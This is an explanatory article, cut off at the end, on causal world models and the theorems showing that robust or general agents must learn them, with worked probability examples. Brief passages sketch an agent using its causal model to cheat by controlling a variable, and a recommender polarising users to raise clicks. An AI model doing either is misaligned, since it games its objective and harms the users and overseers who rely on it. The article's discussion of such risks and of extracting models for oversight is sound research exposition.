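# Causal world models: whether robust agents need them, and whether they make agents dangerous

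## Predicting, intervening and adapting to change

A world model is information in a system that the system, or someone questioning it, can use to predict how its environment behaves. The model is causal if it also predicts the results of interventions, which are changes that somebody makes from outside. Much useful prediction needs no causal knowledge. For example, a hospital can forecast next week's admissions from this week's sales of cough medicine without knowing what makes people ill. But it couldn't use those sales figures to predict what would happen if the city closed its pharmacies.

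The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics of causal models in the last few decades. One worry in artificial intelligence is that a system without a causal model may fail when its circumstances change. Another is that a causal model may make a system better at planning, which means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences against an objective, when that objective may be one nobody wanted it to have. A 2024 theorem about which agents must have learned a causal model is central to the current discussion.

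### Seeing and doing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey: the mercury in a barometer drops, and shortly afterwards there is a storm. Put some numbers on it. Storms occur on 30% of days, and the barometer reads low on 90% of stormy days and on 10% of the others. In 1,000 days there are then 300 storms, 270 of them with a low reading, and 700 calm days, 70 of them with a low reading. Of the 340 low readings, 270 go with a storm, so

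P(storm | low) = 270/340 ≈ 0.79.

This is an observational prediction, a prediction from what people saw together. Now suppose that someone opens the case and pushes the needle down to "low". The chance of a storm that day is the same 0.3 as on any other day:

P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3.

The do() is Pearl's notation for an intervention, and the second line is an interventional prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides the variable's usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. Randomised drug trials aim to do this by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance, which normally affect who takes it, no longer do.

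Air pressure explains the gap between 0.79 and 0.3. A fall in pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Pressure is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. If someone already knows the pressure, reading the needle doesn't improve their forecast.

Mistaking a correlation for a causal effect could kill people when the mistake is about a medicine. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) works through an imaginary drug that physicians prescribe mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In this population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, so an analyst with only these records would surely recommend it. Yet only 25%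 would survive if a health official gave the drug to everybody, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everybody. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, but the harm barely shows in the records because the physicians mostly gave the drug to the people it suited.

### What a causal model contains

The usual way to write down such knowledge is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, with no loops. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables.

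For the barometer, add air pressure to the picture, and assume for simplicity that a storm follows every fall in pressure and never comes without one. Arrows run from pressure to the reading and from pressure to the storm, and

P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

To find the effect of forcing the needle to low, strike out the table for the reading, because pressure no longer determines it, and keep the rest:

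P(pressure, storm | do(low)) = P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

Adding up the cases gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, as it should. The general rule goes by the name of the truncated factorisation formula. For an intervention that sets the variables X to the values x,

P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables Vᵢ outside X,

where paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents, and any state v that conflicts with x gets probability zero. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the formula as the definition of "causal": a Bayesian network is causal if this calculation gives the right result for every intervention.

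A network with the wrong graph can fit the observed data and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose someone has a log of readings and storms but no record of pressure, and believes that low readings cause storms. They draw one arrow, from reading to storm, and fill in the tables from the log. The needle is low on 34% of days, and the probability of a storm is 0.79 after a low reading and 0.045 otherwise. This network reproduces the log perfectly. But it also gives P(storm | do(low)) = 0.79, which is badly wrong, and adding more entries to the log would not expose the error.

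Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the graph is right and includes all the common causes, observational data are enough to compute the effect of any intervention, using the formula above. They add that this condition fails in most real settings, where some confounders go unmeasured. The effect can then be computed from the graph and the data only in some cases.

### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. One can ask a question about the barometer at each level.

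| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The barometer reads low. How likely is a storm? | 0.79 |
| Intervention | If someone forces the needle to low, how likely is a storm? | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual | Yesterday the barometer read low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle at high? | Yes |

The counterfactual is easy in this case, since the pressure had fallen and holding the needle would not have raised it. In general, counterfactuals need more than a causal Bayesian network. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment after which half the patients recover, as do half of the untreated. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save one half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. A perfect randomised trial would give the same result either way. But a patient who died after treatment would have died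 anyway if the treatment does nothing, and would have lived without it if the treatment kills half the patients. Telling these cases apart requires a structural causal model, which replaces the network's probability tables with deterministic functions and puts all the randomness into background variables.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues turned this rule into the causal hierarchy theorem. They proved that observational data almost never settle all interventional questions, and that interventional data almost never settle all counterfactual ones. "Almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such systems has zero probability of being an exception. For the step from observation to intervention, they proved that there are no exceptions. Every causal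 system has a counterpart that produces identical observations but responds differently to some intervention, much as the two barometer networks do.

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities, so larger datasets don't get around it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of causal systems, the further information needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of the problem's size, even after infinite observational data. However, the theorem concerns *all* interventional questions, and particular ones may well be answerable. It also concerns data alone, whereas a scientist or a learning algorithm usually brings assumptions as well.

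### A doctor on a new ward

Richens and Everitt connect prediction with action through the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot relearn the job there by making random decisions and watching what happens.

The doctor is an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve some outcome and would choose differently if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and utility is the quantity the agent tries to maximize on average. Regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. The move to the new ward is a distribution shift, a change in the environment between training and use. The 2024 theorem concerns shifts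 that can be described as interventions, such as a treatment.

In a hypothetical example, 60% of patients on the old ward have an infection. Infection produces a fever in 90% of cases, and 20% of uninfected patients also have a fever. The doctor sees only the fever and labels each patient high or low risk. A correct label (high for infected patients, low for the rest) has a utility of 1, and a wrong one has a utility of 0. The best policy is to label patients with a fever high risk and everyone else low risk. On one possible new ward, A, the earlier treatment cured five in six of the infections. On another, B, it suppressed every fever without affecting the infections.

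| | Old ward | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an infection | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Best policy | High risk if feverish | Low risk for all | High risk for all |
| Expected utility of the best policy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expected utility of the old policy | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Regret of the old policy | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Both new wards have fewer fevers than the old one, but they need opposite policies. To get both right, the doctor has to know that infection causes fever and not the reverse. The old ward's records fit either direction equally well, so the doctor can't learn this from them. A doctor who thought fever caused infection would expect the fever drug on ward B to have prevented most of the infections, and would label everyone there low risk.

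Researchers draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines as causal graphs with three kinds of node: ordinary variables, decisions and utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. A utility node has no arrows out of it. In the doctor's diagram, arrows run from infection to fever, from fever to the label (the decision), and from both infection and label to utility. The decision node has no table until the agent picks a policy. The diagram then becomes an ordinary causal model.

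The doctor's label has no effect on the infection, but in other diagrams the decision affects utility by changing the world. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommendation system chooses posts to get clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and another path runs through the user's opinions. The designers want the system to fit posts to the user's interests. They do not want it to make clicks more predictable by feeding the user polarising material, but the second path lets it score well that way.

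### Three claims

Discussions of causal models in AI tend to slide between three claims:

- Robust agents need causal models.
- Present systems have causal models.
- Having a causal model is what makes a system dangerous.

None of these implies another. Even if an agent needs a causal model to cope with a wide range of shifts, present systems could lack one because they do not cope with a wide enough range. Whether agents need a causal model is a question for mathematical proof, but only experiments on actual systems can show what those systems have learned.

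A causal model could help an agent pursue a harmful objective, but it does not supply the objective. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent with a causal model of its environment can work out how to pursue *any* objective there without further data. The doctor who knows how infection and fever work could use that knowledge to hide infections as readily as to find them. Richens and Everitt also point out that researchers have used causal models to formally define harm, deception and manipulation, and that safety methods built on these definitions need a causal model to work with, so the same knowledge could help to make a system safer.

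The claim that robust agents need causal world models has been disputed the longest. Pearl wrote in 2018 that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", by which he meant systems that fit functions to data without a causal model. He argued that a system that only optimises some property of its observed data stays at the level of association, whatever the property or method. He held that robustness in particular requires a causal model, because associations do not identify which mechanism a change has affected. For example, a doctor who notices only that fevers have become rarer cannot tell which mechanism has changed.

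Meanwhile, deep learning systems were adapting to many new tasks, although nobody had built a causal model into them. Richens and Everitt cite systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Such systems have inductive biases, built-in leanings towards some patterns over others, and these might be enough for good decisions in practice. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns answering every interventional question, while an agent only has to act well, which seems to require much less.

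Some of these systems also learn from more than passive observation. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so it constantly intervenes on its environment. Language models learn from text, some of it written by people who have run experiments. Pearl himself told Amstat News (2023) that one can learn a lot of causal information from books. This weakens the argument of *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), a philosophy paper that draws on Pearl to conclude that language models cannot learn causal relations at all. *The Causal Description Gap* concludes more cautiously that, in the worst cases, training on observational prediction alone need not lead to correct interventional predictions, which is probably closer to what the mathematics supports.

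Older theory on when causal knowledge carries over from one setting to another could not settle the question either. It assumes that all of the learner's assumptions are causal, so using it to conclude that agents need causal models would be what Richens and Everitt call "proof by assumption". The dispute lacked a result that applied to any agent that adapts well, regardless of its training or biases.

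## The theorem that robust agents learn causal models

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, presented such a result at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They proved that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, at least approximately, however it was built or trained. The proof gives a method for reconstructing the causal model by observing only how the agent's policy changes from one shift to the next. If the policies hold enough information to rebuild the model, the agent must have had that information to produce them.

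### Shifts and policy oracles

The recipe needs shifts that the observer can describe without already knowing the causal graph, and many interventions fail this test. Nobody can make infections depend on fevers, for instance, if infections already cause fevers, because the graph would then contain a loop. Richens and Everitt therefore use local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores every other variable. Where Vᵢ would have taken the value v′, it takes f(v′) instead, so that under the shift σ

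P(Vᵢ = v | paᵢ; σ) = the sum of P(Vᵢ = v′ | paᵢ) over all v′ for which f(v′) = v.

If f gives the same output for every input, the local intervention is the standard do(X = x). Other local interventions include moving an object in an image ten pixels to the left and swapping the two values of a yes-or-no variable.

A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. Both new wards in the doctor example fit this scheme. The treatment on ward A sets infection to "no" with probability 5/6 and leaves it alone with probability 1/6. The drug on ward B always sets fever to "no".

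The theorem models the agent as a policy oracle, a black box that takes a shift σ and returns the policy π_σ(d | pa_D) the agent would follow under it. Here d is the decision and pa_D is whatever the agent observes before deciding. The oracle is δ-optimal if, under every shift in the class, its policy's expected utility is within δ of the best possible. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent finds its policies. It might reason them out or practise on thousands of simulated wards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts this definition and reserves the term "robustly capable" for an agent whose policy is optimal under every shift.

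### What the theorems assume and state

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that matters to its utility. They call tasks that meet this condition unmediated. Diagnosis is one, because the doctor's label does not change the infection, and so are most kinds of classification and forecasting. Controlling a robot does not meet the condition, and neither does recommending content when the recommendations change users' opinions.

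The theorem also assumes domain dependence, which means that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise, one policy would be best everywhere, and an agent could memorise it without knowing anything about its surroundings. Domain dependence also implies that the agent can't observe everything that matters. If the doctor had a perfect test for infection, the best policy on every ward would be to copy the test result, and the doctor could be perfectly robust without knowing what causes fevers.

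Theorem 1 is about perfect agents. For almost all tasks that meet both assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph over the ancestors of the utility, along with all of its probabilities. An ancestor is any variable with a path of arrows to the utility, including a path through the decision. Fever is an ancestor in the doctor's diagram because the doctor sees it and acts on it. The patient's hair colour isn't, so a robust doctor doesn't need to know what determines it.

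"Almost all" here means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible tasks, much as a line has no area. A task can be described by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, made up of its probabilities and its rescaled utilities, and the exceptions are the lists that exactly satisfy certain polynomial equations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that affects only how widely another variable is spread, leaving the average, and therefore every expected utility, unchanged. Such exact coincidences have zero probability if the numbers are drawn from a smooth distribution. Near-coincidences have a positive probability, and they cause problems once the agent is less than perfect.

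Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, the observer can still recover an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error in each of the model's probabilities is at most proportional to δ. The recovered graph may lack some arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 states the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out the optimal policy for every shift. A model with small errors gives policies with proportionally small regret. Together, the theorems show that learning to cope with all of these shifts is equivalent to learning the causal model.

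### Recovering a causal model from bets

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a small example. An environment has two variables, X and Y, each equal to 0 or 1. An agent bets on the value of Y without seeing either variable, and wins 1 if it is right and nothing otherwise. An observer knows these rules and can announce any shift to the agent. However, the observer never sees X or Y, and doesn't know whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither. In truth,

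P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.7.

If the observer announces do(X = 0), the agent bets on 0. This shows only that the probability is above one half. To get the actual number, the observer mixes in another shift that would make the agent bet the other way. With probability q the shift is do(X = 0), and with probability 1 − q it is do(X = 0, Y = 1). The agent knows q but not which of the two will happen. Y can be 0 only if the first one happens, so

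P(Y = 0) = 0.7q.

A bet on 0 wins with probability 0.7q and a bet on 1 wins with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714. For smaller q the agent bets on 1, and for larger q it bets on 0. The observer tries many values of q to find where the agent switches, and infers that both bets have an even chance there. The unknown probability p therefore satisfies p × 0.714 ≈ 0.5, so p ≈ 0.7.

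One sentence in Richens and Everitt's simplified proof has the direction of the switch backwards. The decision that is best under do(X = 0) alone is best for q *above* the switch, since at q = 1 the shift is only do(X = 0), but the sentence has it best below. They then estimate the switching point as the share of random values of q at which the agent makes that decision, which is 0.286 in this example. An observer who followed this method would compute an impossible probability of 0.5/0.286 = 1.75. The correct estimate is the share of values at which the agent makes the *other* bet. The full proof has the direction right, so the theorem is unaffected.

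The observer now repeats the exercise for do(X = 1), where the true value of P(Y = 0) is 0.2. The agent bets on 1 under this shift, so the one to mix in is do(X = 1, Y = 0). This gives

P(Y = 0) = 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q,

which equals one half at q = 0.625. The agent bets on 0 below that point and on 1 above it. From the 0.625 the observer recovers 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2. Forcing X to 0 and forcing X to 1 give different probabilities for Y, namely 0.7 and 0.2, so X causes Y. As the graph has no loops, Y does not cause X.

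The observer can also use the agent's bets to work out how often X is 0 when nobody intervenes, even though the agent has never had a stake in X. The observer mixes "no change", with weight q, and do(Y = 1), with weight 1 − q. Suppose the agent switches at q = 0.833. Then P(Y = 0) is 0.5/0.833 = 0.6 in the undisturbed environment. If r is the probability that X is 0, then 0.7r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.6, so r = 0.8. The observer now has the entire causal Bayesian network, which consists of one arrow and the numbers 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2.

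The general formula for the switching point is

q_crit = 1/(1 − Q/Δ₀).

Here Δ₀ is the advantage of one decision over the other under the shift that the observer mixes in, and Q is its (negative) advantage under the shift of interest. For the first pair of bets, Δ₀ = 1 and Q = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which gives 1/1.4 again. The observer knows Δ₀ from the utilities, measures q_crit, and solves for Q.

For larger graphs, the observer repeats the same steps. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a walk-through posted on the forum LessWrong, presents the argument as an induction. The observer starts with a variable that directly affects utility, holds the others fixed by intervention, and varies them one at a time to find which are its parents. The switching points give the variable's probability table. The observer then repeats this for the parents, using the tables already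 found. The method also works for variables with many values, because a local intervention can reduce the values to two, "this value" and "some other value". For a variable like fever, which matters only because the agent sees it, the observer hides all of the agent's other inputs and watches how the agent responds to that one.

### When the agent makes mistakes

Suppose the betting agent may incur a regret of up to 0.05. Under the first mixture, the gap between the two bets is 1 − 1.4q. The agent can make the worse bet whenever this gap is between −0.05 and 0.05, which is when q is between 0.95/1.4 ≈ 0.68 and 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. The agent may switch bets anywhere in that range, so the observer's estimate of the 0.7 may be anywhere between 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67 and 0.5/0.68 ≈ 0.74. For do(X = 1), the same calculation gives an estimate between about 0.16 and 0.24 instead of 0.2.

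The recovered graph still includes the arrow from X to Y, because errors of this size can't account for the difference between 0.7 and 0.2. It might omit the arrow if the second probability were 0.68. The observer adds an arrow only when the error ranges of two estimates don't overlap, so the graph can miss weak effects but never shows an effect that doesn't exist.

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* argues that Theorem 2 also relies on some unstated conditions. One is that an imperfect agent doesn't randomise. If the betting agent did, it could occasionally make the wrong bet at any value of q and still keep its regret within 0.05. An observer who went by the more frequent bet at each q could cope with this, but the range for the switch would double in width, to between 0.64 and 0.79. Another condition is that regret stays low for everything the agent might observe,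 not just on average. A doctor could treat a very rare group of patients badly without much effect on average regret, and an observer could then learn nothing from the policy for that group. The post also finds an assumption that the agent changes its decision at a single point. The betting example doesn't need this assumption, because however often the agent wavers between 0.68 and 0.75, the share of values of q at which it bets on 1 stays within that range. It looks as if these gaps could be repaired by accepting wider error bounds.

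Richens and Everitt tested the recipe on 1,000 random environments. As in the betting example, each had two hidden yes-or-no variables and a yes-or-no decision. The probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between the variables were random. The simulated agent made the better decision unless the worse one was within its regret bound, in which case it chose at random. When the bound was 30% of the utility gap between the two decisions before the shift, the recipe still found the right causal graph in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The recipe's error appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

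This is a good result for such an error-prone agent, but the test was easy. There was only one arrow to find, and the agent's errors were random, so they tended to cancel. If the betting agent chose at random whenever q was between 0.68 and 0.75, the observer's estimate of the switch would be exactly right on average. If the agent consistently favoured one bet in that range, the estimate would move to one end of it. The researchers also computed the agent's policies from the true environment, so the simulation tests the recipe, not whether trained systems learn causal models.

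### Why the result is surprising

A robust agent's policies determine every causal relation among the ancestors of the utility, including relations between variables that the agent never observes. This is more than one would expect, because picking the best decision under a shift requires only the expected utility of each option, which is a fact about a single variable. The betting agent was never asked about X, but its bets imply that X is 0 on 80% of occasions, and on 93% of those where Y is 0.

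The information comes from the mixtures. A single answer from the agent is one bit, "bet on 0" or "bet on 1". But the exact point at which the answer changes as the mixture varies is a real number, and each such point yields one unknown probability. In terms of Pearl's three levels, Richens and Everitt showed that the optimal policies under shifts contain all the knowledge at the level of intervention, though they look like a small part of it.

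Training a system to be robust therefore implicitly requires causal discovery. Everitt's slides for the conference talk describe a medical assistant that learns from the records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A user then says that a doctor has prescribed them painkillers for recurring headaches. The prescription is an intervention on painkiller use, so taking painkillers no longer indicates a new illness. The assistant will diagnose correctly only if it has learned that illness leads to painkiller use and not the reverse. If the training data don't determine the direction, no algorithm can guarantee low regret across such shifts without a further assumption. A little data from the new setting may be enough, though. Fevers affected 62% of patients on the doctor's old ward and affect 27% on ward A, where the treatment acted on infections alone. A doctor who counts the fevers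 there can conclude that infections cause fevers, even without learning who is infected.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment if it can predict the next state from the current state and its own action. Suppose that one variable in the state affects another at each moment. The agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which is the cause, but it needs to know once somebody starts to interfere with one of them.

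### A better good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As Richens and colleagues explain, Conant and Ashby showed that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of the outcome (roughly, its unpredictability) must have a deterministic policy. They then interpreted that policy as a model, but a policy can be deterministic without modelling anything, for example by taking the same action in every state. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that intelligent agents need world models, though people have cited it as proof ever since it was published.

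Low entropy also doesn't mean success in the ordinary sense. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Fighting the rubbish works on some days and not others, so the outcome varies. Doing nothing leaves the streets filthy every day, and because that outcome is perfectly predictable, the regulator that does nothing counts as "good". Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby meant "regulator" as something that keeps outcomes regular and never promised desirable ones. That is a fair defence of Conant and Ashby, but it doesn't help anyone who cites the theorem as evidence about competent agents.

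Several later results repair the good regulator theorem. Wentworth added an information bottleneck. His regulator has to store what it learns before finding out which of many tasks it will face, so it must keep whatever could matter to any of them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the requirements that the regulator see the whole environment and that chance play no part in the outcome. Richens and Everitt's version is stronger in the respects that matter most here. It defines success as high expected utility, and its assumption of domain dependence rules out tasks that a constant policy could solve. The resulting model has to match the environment's true causal structure and probabilities, so it is a model in the ordinary sense.

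### One model serves any objective

Theorem 3 matters for safety because it holds for any utility that is a function of the decision and the environment's variables. For a given shift, an agent can replace the tables of the affected variables, use the rest of the network to compute the expected utility of each decision, and choose the decision with the highest. To pursue a different objective, it can keep the same network and change only the utility function.

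In a new game on the network from the betting example, the agent sees Y and bets on X. It wins 1 for a correct bet on 0 and 2 for a correct bet on 1. If Y is 1 without intervention, X is 1 with probability 0.4, so a bet on 1 is worth 0.8 on average and a bet on 0 is worth 0.6. If someone has forced Y to be 1, seeing it gives the agent no information about X, which is 1 with probability 0.2. A bet on 1 is then worth 0.4 and a bet on 0 is worth 0.8. The agent can play this game optimally the first time, even though it has only bet on Y before.

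The network would also be useful to an agent that wanted to cheat at the original game. An honest agent bets on 0 and wins 60% of the time. If it gained control of X, the same three numbers imply that it could win 80% of the time by setting X to 1 and betting on 1. Nobody would have to teach it this, because it follows from what the agent needed to know to bet robustly. The theorems imply that no one can make an agent robust to all of these shifts while withholding the causal knowledge that would serve a different objective. They don't imply that the agent would look for a chance to cheat, or even that it could carry out the calculation.

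Richens and Everitt suggest that their result could help explain why systems with narrow training have broad abilities. Training across many environments rewards a system for learning a causal model, which the system can then use for tasks it was never trained on. They add that this reward doesn't guarantee the system will learn such a model, because it can't learn one that its training data don't determine.

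"Robust agents learn causal world models" also describes an opportunity for oversight. AI systems already control fusion plasmas and predict protein structures, sometimes without adding much to anyone's understanding of the underlying physics. If a controller is robust enough, its operators could in principle extract and inspect its causal model. How practical this is depends on what the extraction procedure requires.

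### How much the assumptions demand

The set of shifts is enormous. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a companion post to the proof walk-through, points out that mixtures of local interventions can give a variable any distribution. Richens and Everitt say that they can also give all the variables any joint distribution. A "robust" agent in the theorem's sense therefore acts well in every world one could build from the same variables, including worlds in which most patients have five rare diseases at once. No human doctor is robust in this sense. The recipe also takes a lot of work. To fill in the table of one variable among 20 yes-or-no variables, an observer who doesn't already know the graph may have to consider 2¹⁹, or 524,288, settings of the others and find a switching point for each.

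The post also objects that real agents have to notice changes through their senses, while a policy oracle is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with a known shift is strictly easier than coping with an unknown one, a point one of them repeats in the comments. An agent that can cope without being told could ignore the information, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. This argument is valid, but in many tasks no agent could cope without being told. A betting agent that observes nothing can't win under both do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1), whatever it knows. Real agents get around this by gathering evidence as they go. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to infer from their own history which environment they are in. They proved that an agent's memory must distinguish any two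 environments that require conflicting actions in a situation successful agents are likely to reach. The agent can forget differences that never change the best action.

The observer must also know the agent's utility function. If a correct bet on 0 paid 1.2 instead of 1 without the observer knowing, the agent would switch at q ≈ 0.65, and the observer would conclude that the probability was 0.77 when it was 0.7. This makes the recipe less useful for checking an AI system whose real objective is in doubt, which is the case that worries people most. The observer also needs a list of the variables that includes all common causes. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* notes that one could question the same agent in terms of salt intake and blood pressure, or in terms of diet and life expectancy, and get a different causal model each time. The post concludes that the theorem is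 about what the agent's behaviour implies, and does not show that any such model exists inside the agent.

The assumption that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment matters least. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove it, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the theorem without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

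### Agents that are robust to only a few shifts

Real systems are robust to some changes and not to others, and the theorem does not require such systems to have a full causal model. An agent trained on both of the doctor's new wards could memorise the right policy for each without knowing why it worked. A lookup table that covered every mixture would contain the causal model, so the theorem holds even for agents that memorise, but a table with three entries would contain very little of that model.

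In the betting example, the agent needs to know less if it faces fewer shifts. If it faces only do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), without mixtures, it only needs to know which side of one half each probability lies on. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.6, it would bet on 0 both times and would not need to know that X affects Y. With mixtures in which q goes up in steps of 0.1, a perfect agent must switch its bet somewhere between q = 0.7 and q = 0.8, which places the first probability between 0.625 and 0.714. Finer steps narrow the range further. Richens and Everitt expect that, in general, agents that are robust to fewer shifts have to learn a less complete model.

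Being excellent in the training environment is compatible with badly wrong beliefs about a change outside it, even for an agent that knows the exact effects of all its own actions there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, construct an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. They write down two causal models that agree on everything the AI could observe in training, whichever treatment it gives. Then some patients start to take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at an improved level. Working through the equations gives the following chances of a good outcome:

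| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI that had learned either model would give the second treatment throughout its training and look equally competent. For the new patients, an AI with the first model would still give the second treatment, while an AI with the second model would switch to the first treatment. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out decisions in advance, mainly when the value the intervention imposes was already common in training. In this example the observer can't rule out either treatment, however long the AI's record of good decisions is.

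## Agents that act over time, and whether the model is inside them

A robot's actions change the situation it will face next, unlike a doctor's diagnosis, which leaves the patient's infection as it was. In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that acts over many steps and can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, whatever its design or training. This theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, whereas the 2024 theorem kept the task fixed and varied the environment.

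### Goals that measure a probability

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and these probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximate table of these probabilities, because anyone with that table can simulate the environment.

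A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, one sequence might be going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot chooses the repair only if the repair is likely enough to succeed, so its choice provides information about its environment, and the proof uses such choices as measurements.

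Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a left button and then open the door on at most k of ten pushes, or press a right button and then open it on more than k of ten. The robot can't influence the count, so it can only pick the likelier outcome at the start. If k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so the robot should press the right button. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it should press the left one. If the observer sees the robot switch to the left button when k reaches 7, they can calculate that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, a perfect robot switches at 70, which narrows the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

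As with the betting agent, the observer learns a number from the point at which a yes-or-no choice flips.

Real agents fall short of perfection. Suppose that an agent's chance of reaching any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then the error in the recovered value of a transition probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the sticky door, with δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.034 at a depth of 401. An agent that is only half as good as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) still has an error of at most 0.092 at a depth of 101. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so an agent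 can meet the theorem's conditions and still be badly wrong about how often rare accidents happen.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a world model. For example, a robot that has to get through one of two doors on its next move only needs to know which door opens more often. It would make the same choice whether the doors opened 70% and 40% of the time or 90% and 10%, so its choices don't narrow down the transition probabilities. The betting agent also made only one decision at a time, but its observer could estimate probabilities precisely by adjusting the environment in small amounts. In a fixed environment, the observer needs goals that involve many tries to get the same precision.

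Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered transition probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

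The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed this assumption for agents with δ below one half. The limit makes sense because a robot that tossed a coin to choose its button would always do at least half as well as the best robot, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good only at choices between two sequences. These are far fewer than all possible goals, whose number grows doubly exponentially with depth.

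### Average performance and partial views

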